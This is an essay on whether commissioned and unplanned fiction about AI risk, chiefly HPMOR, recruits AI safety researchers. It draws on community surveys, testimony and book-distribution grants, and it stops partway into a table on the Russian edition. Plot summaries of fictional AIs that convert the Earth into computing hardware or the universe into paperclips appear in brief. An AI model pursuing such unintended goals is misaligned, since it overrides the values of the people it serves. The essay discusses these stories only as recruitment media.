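# Commissioned fiction about AI risk: contests, funded stories and whether they recruit researchers

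## Unplanned stories, commissioned stories and what recruitment means

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some researchers count human extinction among the possible outcomes. AI safety research is the technical work of preventing such harm. It consists of developing ways to give a system the intended goals (a problem called alignment), to find out what a trained system will do, and to stop it when it does something unintended.

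In 2010 only a handful of people worked on AI risk for a living. Some who do so now say a story first drew them in, and the one they name most often is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan novel that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky serialised free online between 2010 and 2015. Since about 2021 charities and donors have paid for stories through contests, prizes, retreats and film funding, hoping for a similar effect.

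Commissioned fiction is a story, film or imagined world made because an organisation offered a prize, grant or fee for it. Unplanned fiction is a story written without such an offer that later drew readers towards AI safety. Recruitment here means that a reader goes on to do AI safety research because of a story, and would otherwise have started later or not at all. A story can be widely read without recruiting anyone. A researcher's sincere belief that a book changed her life does not establish recruitment either, because she might have found the field another way.

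### The novel and its reading list

HPMOR has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Yudkowsky starts from one change to J. K. Rowling's books: Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and the couple bring the boy up on science. At eleven, Harry goes to Hogwarts and begins testing magic by experiment with Draco Malfoy and Hermione Granger. The book found a large audience, though readers were divided over it. By early 2017 it had nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net, where it first appeared, according to the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* entry in Fanlore, a fan-run encyclopedia.

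AI hardly figures in the plot of HPMOR, which is about how to think. On the book's *More Info* page, Yudkowsky set out a Rule of Rationalist Fiction, under which a hero should excel by thinking in patterns "that readers can, in principle, adopt for themselves". He also told readers who wanted to know everything Harry knows to read the Sequences, his blog posts of 2006 to 2009 on human reasoning and its errors. The edited version, *Rationality: A-Z*, is a long introduction to the ideas behind three organisations with which he was closely involved: the discussion site LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and which worked on the mathematics of AI alignment.

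The author's notes published with new HPMOR chapters appealed to readers more directly. In *Author's Notes Ch. 94* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed readers to CFAR's workshops and newsletter and mentioned a coming MIRI workshop for mathematicians. In *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013), he announced that the investor Peter Thiel would match $250,000 of donations to MIRI. In another note, he tied full-time work on the novel to readers giving CFAR a total of $1 million, and added that CFAR was hiring. Readers could go from the novel to a workshop on the mathematics of AI by following links within Yudkowsky's circle.

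### How far the novel was an accident

Nobody commissioned HPMOR, but its effect on the field was not necessarily an accident. In November 2023, 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* said that Yudkowsky wrote the book "explicitly as a recruiting tool". The reporter quoted no statement from Yudkowsky saying so, admitted to not having read the novel, and later in the article gave a milder purpose, to expose people to "rational thinking".

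Yudkowsky's own statements are mixed. He told an interviewer in 2015 that the plot had "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, and that he would have to supply any reason for the choice of setting after the fact. In the comments on *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), Gretta Duleba's long interview with him, a reader asked which parts of the story had been the point of it. He answered that it grew from a "plot bunny", fan writers' term for an idea that will not leave them alone, and not from "some grand scheme". In the 2013 note with the Thiel appeal, he said he was writing the story "for fun".

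In *Author's Note 119*, published as the serial ended, Yudkowsky called HPMOR "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime" and kept it apart from his "real work" on alignment. But a few paragraphs later he listed, among truths too long to explain briefly, why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" to that work. He also wrote that MIRI wanted competent mathematicians.

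Others remember the novel having a purpose from early on. About fifteen years after *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* began, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that Yudkowsky had decided on it as a way to help AI safety. Alexander was one of many friends who "gingerly suggested" that this was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, but he conceded that hundreds of thousands of people then read it. James D. Miller, an economist who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in a 2012 book, reasoning that lessons in clear thinking could help readers get past their initial disbelief at talk of an AI apocalypse. Miller shared Yudkowsky's opinions, but he thought it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that more rational people would come to agree with them.

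Most of these accounts were written in hindsight. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Hero Licensing* takes place in 2010 and discusses his fiction alongside his AI work, but he wrote most of it in 2014 and says the conversation never happened. The statements that tie the novel to recruiting mathematicians date from 2012 or later, after the mathematicians had already turned up. The novel was meant to teach from the beginning, though. LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* page lists his essay "Rationalist Fiction", published in 2009, the year before the first chapter.

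Nobody planned the size and make-up of HPMOR's readership. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), a post about recruiting for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), the institute's representative wrote that "perhaps surprisingly" HPMOR was one of its best tools, because so many people in mathematics and computer science departments were reading it. The post gives no figures, but the surprise suggests that the institute had not planned for these readers, though it stood to gain most from doing so. In 2015 Yudkowsky classed the book with the projects that make him think "gosh that sure worked", an outcome he put at no more than one attempt in three. A contest organiser can therefore ask for fiction that teaches, as HPMOR was designed to do, but would find it harder to commission a readership like HPMOR's.

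### Other stories without a commission

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is a My Little Pony fan fiction by a writer who uses the name Iceman. A toy company wants an online game, and the AI that runs it has the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". To do this, the AI persuades people to upload their minds into a pony world, and in time it converts the Earth and much else into computing hardware. Most of the pony world's citizens are happy, so readers still argue over whether the ending is good.

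*Universal Paperclips* (2017) is a browser game by Frank Lantz. The player begins by clicking a button to make a single paperclip and ends by turning all the matter in the universe into paperclips. Lantz took the premise from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and no reason to stop. The player does the optimising, so the game conveys the argument with very little text.

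Max Harms's Crystal trilogy, which opens with *Crystal Society* (2016), is narrated by one of several goal-seeking AI minds that share a robot body and bargain over what it does. The narrator is the one that wants human attention and esteem. Harms later worked as a researcher at MIRI, but this doesn't show that writing the novels led him there, because an interest in AI could have led to both.

None of these three works has HPMOR's reputation for bringing people into the field, and nobody in AI safety mentions many other stories about dangerous machines. Judging unplanned fiction by HPMOR alone would be survivorship bias, because it counts a rare success and overlooks the failures. It would also set an unfair standard for commissioned fiction. If most unpaid stories recruit nobody, a prize-winning story that recruits nobody has done about as well as a typical unpaid one.

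### Writing, distribution and follow-up

Funders can pay for three different things, which discussions of "funding fiction" often conflate. The first is the writing itself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, funded this with its 2022 contest in worldbuilding, the design of a coherent imagined world with its own history and institutions in which stories can be set. The second is funded distribution, which means paying to give an existing story to chosen readers. 404 Media reported that in 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good), gave $28,000 for copies of HPMOR for mathematics olympiad winners. The third is follow-up, such as having someone write to the readers afterwards or offering them a workshop or summer school.

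The 2012 recruiting post already described plans at two of these points. The Singularity Institute was pricing a cheap printing in Taiwan of HPMOR's opening chapters, to send to leading mathematics and computer science departments. It was also running SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted school students, for roughly $30,000. It wanted to build a network of mathematically able people whom it could introduce to promising students, so that an interested student would always have a "next person" to talk to. One commenter objected to another of the post's ideas, sending bright students a book of essays on global catastrophes, because it would look like spam and "send crank signals". Another replied that he would at least open any book that came in the mail. Neither objected to the summer school.

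Follow-up is the easiest of the three to leave out, since a funder can count printed books and prize-winning stories as soon as they appear. The organiser of a Russian edition of HPMOR wrote in *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum* that his group had contact details for 1,500 current and former olympiad winners who had received copies, but that nobody had written to them, apart from one email about a fellowship to some who were still at school.

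This complicates any comparison between HPMOR and the stories that came after it. No funder paid for the writing, and the website cost very little. But MIRI and CFAR had paid staff, ran workshops and relied on donations, and the novel's author directed readers to them every few chapters. If HPMOR recruited people, those organisations may deserve some of the credit. A prize story with no workshop behind it is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, even if it is the better story.

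### From reader to researcher

Going from a story to a research post takes roughly six steps. Someone reads the story, becomes curious about an idea in it, reads further (usually non-fiction), contacts people who work on the subject, trains through a degree, a fellowship or self-study, and takes a job. People skip steps or take them out of order, and most drop out at each step.

A commenter on the 2012 post, a twenty-year-old second-year mathematics student who was already persuaded about AI risk and eager to do research, asked how to find out whether they had the ability and which textbooks to study. The institute's representative replied with an email address and a link to some suggestions. Whatever had persuaded the student, a story or something else, could do no more at that stage, because the student needed a teacher.

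Each kind of evidence covers only part of the path from seeing a story to working on AI risk. Views, downloads and sales measure reach, which is how many people saw a work and for how long, regardless of its effect on them. Reach is only the first step, and a download doesn't guarantee that anyone read the work. Contest records contain a lot about the people who entered but almost nothing about the people who read the winning stories. Experiments can follow readers a little further. Researchers randomly assign people to receive a story or something else, then ask both groups what they think, so a difference in the answers comes from the story. But they usually ask within minutes or weeks, and a career takes years.

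Surveys of people already in the field can record what researchers remember reading first. They miss readers who enjoyed the same book and went into other work, so they can't give a success rate, and they rely on memories that people may have reshaped into a better story. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the two ends of the path from reader to researcher. Evidence about the middle, where people write to a stranger or apply to a course, is in the files of training programmes, and those files help only if somebody asked applicants what had brought them.

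In the 2013 note about CFAR workshops, Yudkowsky thanked a fan named Neel Nanda for making an e-book of the first 87 chapters of HPMOR. A Neel Nanda, presumably the same person, later became a prominent AI safety researcher, leading work at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. We can't tell from the note what happened in between, or what he would have done without the novel. The Russian organiser, who firmly believes that HPMOR recruits people, concedes that Russian children who are drawn to mathematics and computing often like this sort of book. Some of those children would have reached AI safety anyway.

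A small readership makes the problem worse for commissioned stories. If HPMOR had 300,000 readers and 100 of them became safety researchers because of it (both numbers are hypothetical), that would be one in 3,000. An equally persuasive prize-winning story with 3,000 readers would then produce one researcher, some years later, whom surveys would probably miss. A lack of visible recruits from a little-read story is therefore weak evidence that it failed, and its funders have equally little ground for saying that it worked.

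### Main events, 2010 to 2025

- **February 2010:** Yudkowsky posts the first chapter of HPMOR.
- **2012:** The Singularity Institute describes HPMOR as one of its best tools for reaching young mathematicians.
- **2012:** Iceman publishes *Friendship is Optimal*.
- **March 2015:** Yudkowsky publishes HPMOR's final chapter.
- **2016:** Max Harms publishes *Crystal Society*.
- **2017:** Frank Lantz releases *Universal Paperclips*.
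- **July to September 2018:** A Russian crowdfunding campaign raises 11.4 million roubles (about $175,000) to print HPMOR.
- **2019:** The Long-Term Future Fund grants $28,000 to give HPMOR to mathematics olympiad winners.
- **2021:** The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, holds a creative writing contest with cash prizes.
- **2022:** FLI runs its worldbuilding contest.
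- **December 2022:** The organisers of the Russian edition begin sending copies to olympiad winners.
- **April 2025:** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, publishes *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario told as a narrative.

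## What people in the field say brought them in

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and other causes, surveyed 217 people who did such work or might go on to do it, and asked each for an "origin story". Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, read all the answers and recorded which book, website, class or friend came first in each. HPMOR came up often enough to get its own category.

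### Who took the 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy's survey was open only to people it invited. The foundation asked well-connected figures in technical AI safety, biosecurity, emerging technologies and community-building to recommend others with promising careers. The test was whether they would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to stop magic from barring the person from the field forever. The foundation mainly wanted people whose careers had begun to look valuable to it since mid-2017, so that their answers would describe recent influences. It reports that 217 of the 242 people it invited replied. It offered each of them $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours.

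Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted the 217 respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. Some were heading for technical AI work and others for AI policy, general policy, community-building or research on priorities, but the direction of a large group, many of them young, was unclear. About 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied a science, engineering or computing subject. Because not all of them were AI safety researchers, a book's share among them could be higher or lower than its share among AI safety researchers.

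### First contact

After the origin story, Rose asked how each person had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". The foundation coined this phrase for the survey to cover effective altruism, work on global catastrophes and the parts of the rationality community's thinking that concerned improving the world. A novel such as HPMOR could therefore count as someone's first contact even though it has little to do with AI. Someone who discovered rationality through the novel in 2012 and AI risk through a lecture in 2016 would still be recorded as having first learned about these ideas from HPMOR.

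Rose gave each answer up to three tags, though most people got one. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR and the person then read the whole thing, loved it and spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose would tag HPMOR and not the friend. Rose explained in a footnote that anyone could have played the friend's part, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but conceded that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

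Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 first contacts, or 36%, if any one-to-one relationship counts. Rose's narrower tag for personal contact covered roughly a quarter and was still the most common tag. Some of the novel's readers must therefore also have been brought in partly by a friend, and funding a story doesn't supply that friend's recommendation.

Rose's commentary on the tags gives no percentage for HPMOR, but says that a "somewhat larger percentage" of these respondents came from LessWrong and from HPMOR than in a much bigger survey of the effective altruism movement the same year. The number of respondents for any single source was small. School and university classes accounted for 4% of first contacts, or about nine people, and podcasts for about 2%, or four people. One commenter calculated that with so few answers, the true figure for classes could be anywhere from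 2.1% to 7.7%. Any percentage for HPMOR would be similarly uncertain.

HPMOR is the only work of fiction that Rose discusses. The other accounts involve people, organisations and non-fiction. Two respondents came in through a class the philosopher Peter Singer taught at Princeton. Four found 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, by searching the web for something like careers with a large impact. One found a local effective altruism group on Meetup.com. Several named the blog Wait But Why, whose long post on superintelligence drew on the work of Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Wait But Why introduced half as many people as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and Rose had not expected it to do so well.

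The median respondent was 20 at first contact, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year of first contact was 2015, when Yudkowsky finished HPMOR. Rose estimated that most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018. The complete novel was new then and its readers were still talking about it, so HPMOR probably did better than it would in a later survey. But the survey also missed many people who had been in the field for a long time, and some of them must have followed the serial from 2010. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

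### How much credit went to writing

The first thing a person reads need not be the thing that mattered most. Rose measured importance separately, in four ways.

For the first measure, Rose asked people to brainstorm anything since their teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability. They then picked the four most important factors, giving 867 answers that ranged from named organisations to "my mom". The second measure counted how many people mentioned an item anywhere in the brainstorming. After the brainstorming, Rose showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. For the third measure, an item got 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for hindrance. If someone ticked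 both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item got the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. An item's score was its share of all the points. The fourth measure asked for the three most helpful items on the list.

Among the 34 items, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, content such as books and blogs 20 to 30%, and meetup groups and discussion sites 10 to 20%. Only the first measure allowed Rose to credit individual people as well, and when he did, content fell to about 15%, compared with 40% for organisations and 30% for people. These categories together made up 38% of the 867 answers, so the listed books, blogs and articles account for around 6% of all the factors respondents put among their four most important. Fiction's share must be smaller, because the category also includes non-fiction by Singer and Bostrom.

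Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* names seven influences that scored highly however the question was asked. Three of them are the works of individual authors (Bostrom, Singer and Yudkowsky), and each scored as well as whole organisations. The published ranking counts Yudkowsky's works as one item, so it doesn't separate the novel from the essays he sent its readers to. CFAR, which runs workshops, was in a second group that scored well on only some measures.

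Rose did not adjust these scores for cost. A novel costs much less than an organisation with staff, so writing may look better per dollar than its share of the credit suggests. To benefit from this, a funder would need to predict which authors will become as influential as Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and the survey doesn't show how to do that.

Rose also checked whether people's answers were consistent, and often they weren't. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth ranked one organisation or work among the most important things in their lives, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people had to think of it unprompted. The foundation was paying the respondents and knew who had written each answer. Open Philanthropy suggested that people asked whether an organisation had helped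 them may answer, without noticing, whether they like it. Similarly, a reader who loved HPMOR could overstate its influence on them.

Rose also worried that the list had left out an important source. If many people had owed their start to one, they should have named it in their answers to the open questions. Those answers turned up no neglected story, and the closest thing to a surprise was Wait But Why, which was important to only a few respondents.

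### Other surveys of the community

Rose used the 2020 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for comparison. It was open to anyone in the effective altruism movement, took about 20 minutes and drew roughly ten times as many people. Respondents chose one answer from a fixed list to say where they had first heard of effective altruism. About 16% chose a personal contact, 13% chose 80,000 Hours and 9% chose a book, article or blog post. HPMOR was not an option and appears only in comments that some people added after choosing LessWrong, so the figure for that website includes the novel's readers.

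Which source ranks highest depends partly on who distributes the survey. About a quarter of the 2020 respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities removed them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from about 13% to about 8%. The analysts called this an extreme over-correction, because people who started with 80,000 Hours are also more likely to read its newsletter. Surveys shared on LessWrong, where HPMOR's readers gather, have the same problem. When the first EA survey came out, members of the movement objected that it had probably included far more LessWrong users than people from in-person groups.

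In the more recent *EA Survey 2022*, 58.0% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, 44.0% named personal contact and 36.8% named local or university groups. LessWrong and Alexander's blog had both become less common as first sources. If people who came through HPMOR are still counted under LessWrong, their share has probably shrunk too, although people could also be reading the novel without going on to the site.

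Surveys of LessWrong users could help find the novel's readers, but they vary widely in size. The 2016 survey had over 3,000 respondents. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reports an unofficial survey with 61. Even if one in a hundred LessWrong users got their start from a particular story, a random sample of 61 would more likely than not include none of them.

The published analyses of the two 2020 surveys mention no commissioned story, film or contest, and could hardly have done so, because the contests began only in 2021. The EA Survey's fixed categories would have hidden one anyway. Respondents who came in through a film had to write it in under "other", and the analysts grouped the few such replies with Wikipedia, news articles and podcasts. Fiction was not among the three leading factors in 2022 either, but anyone drawn in by FLI's contest would have joined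 only a few months earlier.

### Testimony

Fiction looks more influential in individual accounts than in the surveys. The strongest account is Scott Alexander's, in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Alexander wrote that he still meets young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them why in public, they mention their advisor, but later, in private, "they admit it was the fanfic", meaning Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. He thought the novel had won over a substantial percentage of the world's most gifted science undergraduates and had bought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor". In an earlier post about grant proposals, he said only that "a surprising number of people" come into rationality and effective altruism through it.

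Alexander gives no number of students, and the estimate in billions holds only if the novel caused their whole careers. The students he meets are also unusual, since many will know him through a blog that HPMOR's readers have followed for years. One figure in the Open Philanthropy survey does fit what he says about MIT. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have well over twice as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely as one from Oxford or Cambridge to end up among the 217. Rose could not explain the difference, and Yale had a similar rate.

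Alexander's anecdote also suggests that people understate the influence of fiction when others are listening. A LessWrong commenter argued similarly that most people want to seem serious, so they don't like to admit that a film or novel changed their lives. If that is right, the surveys undercount fiction's influence, especially the Open Philanthropy survey, because the funder could see who wrote what. Among rationalists the pressure could go the other way. HPMOR is a book many of them have in common, and naming it as your starting point shows other rationalists that you belong. A student alone with Alexander, who has praised the book in print, might feel some of that pressure.

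A LessWrong curator recalls that at a 2014 CFAR reunion, some attendees looked for yes-or-no questions that would split the participants evenly. The first one that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" If about half said yes, the novel had clearly done a lot to bring people to CFAR. But the question was about attending the reunion, and going to a CFAR workshop falls short of doing AI safety research. HPMOR readers were also especially likely to be there, because Yudkowsky had advertised the workshops in his notes to new chapters. The curator didn't say how many people took part.

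One commenter told Max Harms that his Crystal trilogy was a major reason they had become concerned about AI safety. The books had helped them grasp the difference between a mind that is merely faster and one that is better in kind, and this led them to Bostrom's work. That took them as far as the third of the six steps from a story to a job, and they didn't say whether they went any further. They were writing to Harms on the day his new novel came out, so their account was unlikely to be balanced. Harms says that several people in AI safety have credited *Crystal Society* with making them aware of the risk.

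Harms also says HPMOR helped bring researchers including Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász into work on existential risk. In Nanda's case this fits the 2013 e-book, if he was the fan who made it. Three named researchers are better evidence than a rumour about MIT. But HPMOR's supporters name such researchers because the novel helped recruit them, and nobody keeps a list of researchers who read it as teenagers but entered the field because of a supervisor.

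Several other people mention films and novels that changed their minds about other subjects, such as the treatment of farm animals. No one in these accounts, or in those about AI, credits a commissioned story.

### Who is missing, and what memory adds

Rose described the Open Philanthropy data as "primarily data about success stories". It has almost nothing on people who started towards this work and turned away, or who would have started if something had gone differently. This is a serious gap for judging fiction, because a reader who found HPMOR's hero insufferable, and concluded that the people who recommended the book must be too, would never have been invited to take part. The data suggests that such readers exist. Rose classed ten of the 34 listed items as rationalist or close to it, and these drew negative reactions more often than the others did, even though the respondents had stayed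 and had good careers in the field.

People also leave at different rates depending on how they arrived. Comparing the 2019 and 2020 EA Surveys, one of the analysts saw signs that people who had come in through podcasts between about 2014 and 2017 were dropping out of the sample, while those who came through a personal contact remained more consistently. A novel, like a podcast, reaches people alone and gives them nobody to meet afterward. If people who come in through stories leave in the same way, a count of newcomers taken soon after a contest would overstate how many stay.

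Memory also distorts these accounts. Open Philanthropy asked its survey respondents what age would have been best for them to hear about these ideas. The average answer was 16, four years younger than the median age at which they actually had, and hardly anyone wished they had waited. Open Philanthropy cautioned that respondents may want to seem as if they were always sympathetic, and may remember their younger selves as already half-persuaded. Rose still took the answers as a real, though weaker, argument for reaching people at school. The same two biases apply to people's memories of a story they read at fifteen, and a plot with a hero and an ending is also easier to recall than a string of conversations.

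The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the story. After asking about the four top factors, Rose asked whether something else would have had a similar effect, but respondents could only guess. A better clue came from 13 of the 217 accounts (6%), in which people said they had come across two of the relevant communities separately, usually rationality and effective altruism or Bostrom's work and effective altruism, and had found the connection only later. Rose had not asked about this and assumed that the true number was much higher. Those people had at least two ways in, so if one had been a novel, taking it away would at most have delayed their arrival.

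Harms has considered the same possibility in his own case. He grew up reading *Dune* and now thinks about superintelligence for a living, but he allows that the reading may not have led to the work, since both could come from a disposition he was born with. Nobody can rule that out from one person's history, and none of these surveys has a comparison group.

The surveys also can't measure how much sooner a story brought someone in, but they suggest how large the gain might be. Rose's respondents would have liked to start about four years earlier, and a story that drew them in at 16 would have let them do so.

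### When a contest's recruits should appear

The 2020 survey still helps to estimate when a contest's recruits should become known in the field. Rose compared the respondents' average year of first contact with the ideas, 2015, with the period in which recommenders had noticed them, and concluded that it often takes two to four years to go from hearing about the ideas to being known to senior people in the field. By that estimate, readers who first met AI risk through FLI's 2022 contest should have become known between 2024 and 2026.

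A survey on Open Philanthropy's pattern covers people who came to notice during the previous three years. To catch everyone whose first contact was in year *a*, it has to run in year *a* + 4 or *a* + 5, late enough for the slowest to have emerged and early enough that the quickest are still inside the three-year window. This rule fits the original 2020 survey, for which it gives first contacts in 2015 or 2016.

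| Story or contest | First readers | Recruits come to notice | Best years for a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum writing contest | 2021 | 2023 to 2025 | 2025 or 2026 |
| FLI worldbuilding contest | 2022 | 2024 to 2026 | 2026 or 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |

Until about 2024, then, if people in the field didn't mention the contests, that was no evidence that the contests had failed to recruit researchers. It is only now starting to become evidence. It is still too early to judge *AI 2027* by what people say brought them in, whatever the scenario has done for public discussion.

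The estimate of two to four years is rough and may well be too short, because Rose could measure it only in people who had already been noticed by 2020, which left out anyone slower. A commenter who worked on the EA Survey added that only about a quarter of its most engaged respondents, and a fifth of those employed by effective altruist organisations, had joined after 2017, so most staff had been involved for three years or more. Many contest readers will be school pupils, and a sixteen-year-old who read a winning entry in 2022 is now twenty, the age at which the typical respondent in 2020 had just heard of the ideas. But a newcomer who can go straight to an AI safety fellowship may take much less time than someone did in 2015, and the field's growth since then has probably made that easier.

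People can also keep discovering a story after the prize is paid. The students Alexander meets must have read HPMOR years after its last chapter came out, so any delay between reading it and entering the field began then. A winning entry that people still recommend to friends would go on producing recruits into the 2030s, while one that nobody opens after the announcement can only recruit the people who had already read it.

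Even a survey in the right year could miss a contest that worked. If one in a hundred newcomers owed their start to FLI's contest, which would be a remarkable success, a random sample of 217 would include about two of them on average, with an 11% chance of including none. If the share were one in two hundred, the chance of including none would rise to about a third. Those sampled would also have to think to mention the contest, and an entrant who spent a month designing a future world for a prize might instead list the friend who suggested it.

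## Giving copies of a fan novel to olympiad winners

Funded distribution of HPMOR comes close to a field trial, because the text stays the same and only the delivery changes. Organisers have tried it twice with students who compete in olympiads, annual maths and science contests for school pupils. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin won backing for a $28,000 plan to hand out printed sets at two international contests. Mikhail Samin, who organised the Russian edition, began sending sets to olympiad winners in December 2022. In 2025 a critic mistook Samin's project for the result of Yagudin's grant and attacked him for wasting it.

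### Yagudin's grant

Yagudin applied on behalf of a Russian effective altruism group, which had oral agreements with the organisers of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, due in Kyiv in 2019, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), due in St Petersburg in 2020. The organisers would hand out the novel as a prize, and the group could add a CFAR leaflet about effective altruism and rationality. Every competitor would receive a set, not only the "winners" mentioned in the grant's one-line description. He expected about 200 students in Kyiv and 450 in St Petersburg, so the grant works out at $43 a set.

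The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended Yagudin's $28,000 grant, but the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then ran the fund, had to approve it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the official record of that grant round, a private donor took on the grant before the Centre had decided. The official total of $875,150 excludes it, although 404 Media described the money as a gift from the fund.

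Oliver Habryka (2019), the fund manager who most favoured the grant, explained the recommendation in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*. He judged HPMOR's effect on readers from his own observations and his own ideas about rationality training. He had also worked on LessWrong, so he was not a neutral judge of the novel. He thought olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that the contestants are young enough not to have chosen a university yet. At the SPARC summer programme, he had found the participants altruistic and ambitious about improving their own thinking. He also wanted to avoid putting social pressure on minors, and he trusted the olympiad organisers, who regularly work with them, to handle that.

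Habryka called the team "the weakest link in the argument". He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that the group was coordinating with SPARC and the people behind the Russian printing of HPMOR, who had both done this kind of thing before, and he thought little could go wrong. But Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, said his printing had no connection with the grant. Elsewhere he called the claim of coordination false and said he was surprised to learn of the grant. If Samin is right, one of Habryka's two reasons for trusting the team was mistaken.

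### Objections to the 2019 plan

Commenters first asked why the books cost so much. Yagudin replied that $43 was an upper limit he had set when he was unsure what on-demand printing would cost. He now expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for Kyiv and less for the larger St Petersburg order. The novel is about 2,000 pages long, so each set for Kyiv came in four hardcover volumes.

The novel's length was the more serious objection. One commenter calculated that a set would weigh about two kilograms and said they would find an unrequested one a nuisance. Another worried that students who would happily try a 200-page book might never open an 1,800-page one. This commenter suggested splitting the novel into six volumes, sending the first two or three, and inviting students to email for the rest, which would also start a conversation with those who wrote in. CFAR already gave a booklet of the opening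 chapters to people at its workshops.

Habryka replied that a large prize would feel more significant than a booklet, especially from organisers who had read the novel themselves. He thought that having to send an email or fill in a form would put off more students than the sight of four thick books. He had lent his printed set to at least five people, perhaps one of whom would have read the novel from a link or a few chapters, and he had had less success with the booklets. This is very little evidence, since it comes from a few friends of an enthusiast, and Habryka himself described the choice as a close one.

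One commenter liked the idea of trying both versions. Yagudin said there was no time before Kyiv but that he would bear it in mind for St Petersburg. If he had randomly given half of the 450 students the full set and the other half the booklet, a short questionnaire a few months later would have shown which version more of them had read, a question the two sides had argued over at length. It would not have shown how the novel affects careers.

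Others asked why the books should go to mathematicians and not to budding engineers. Habryka thought that mathematical skill better indicated general intelligence and was more useful for alignment. He also pointed out that a mathematics student inspired by the book could turn to SPARC, its European counterpart ESPR and a wider network of people around the olympiads. Other competitions had less support of this kind. A commenter supported him by citing *Invisible Geniuses* (2018), by the economists Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best American departments. Only about one contestant in twelve wins gold, though, and mathematical talent doesn't make a student more likely to change plans because of a free book.

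Habryka was also considering books for other competitions, but wanted to "wait and see how these grants play out" first. That would have required someone to find out what the students did with the books. In the part of the application that Habryka quoted, the leaflet was the only thing planned for after the prize-giving.

Medallists disagree about the idea. In a 2025 discussion of Samin's project, one IMO medallist wrote that olympiad winners were not an especially useful audience and that there was no value in sending the novel to potential alignment researchers. Another said they had got into AI safety partly because they had read HPMOR ten years earlier, and found the plan "extremely reasonable".

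### What happened to the money

Samin also said that Yagudin's group should have returned most of the grant because the 2020 IMO had been cancelled. In fact, the organisers postponed it to September 2020 and ran it remotely, with contestants sitting the papers in their own countries. Nobody could hand out two-kilogram prizes in St Petersburg, and posting them to about a hundred countries would have cost far more than Yagudin had budgeted.

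Samin's "most" is right if the St Petersburg books were never sent. At $43 a set, the 200 sets for Kyiv would have cost $8,600 and left about $19,400, or a little more if the Kyiv printing was cheaper. Any refund would have gone to the private donor, so it would not appear in the fund's accounts. The Long-Term Future Fund's record shows that the donor decided to pay, but not how many sets were delivered in Kyiv or what happened to the St Petersburg half. The grant can't be counted as a success or a failure because it isn't clear that the books reached the students.

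The same round included $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, which trains aspiring alignment researchers, and $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, to spend more time on alignment. Turner was already doing the research, and his grant was about as large as the one for 650 students who might never start. Harms credits HPMOR with helping to bring in researchers including Turner.

### The Russian edition

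Samin's project was much larger, and its costs are easier to follow. His group printed 21,000 Russian sets of three hardcover volumes with money from the 2018 crowdfunding campaign. He had promised to spend at least as much on books and postage as the campaign raised. When the campaign money ran out, the group spent about 2.2 million roubles of its own, between $20,000 and $35,000 at the exchange rates of those years. Copyright prevents the group from selling the remaining books.

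| Where the sets had gone by January 2025 | Sets (approximate) | Share of the printing |
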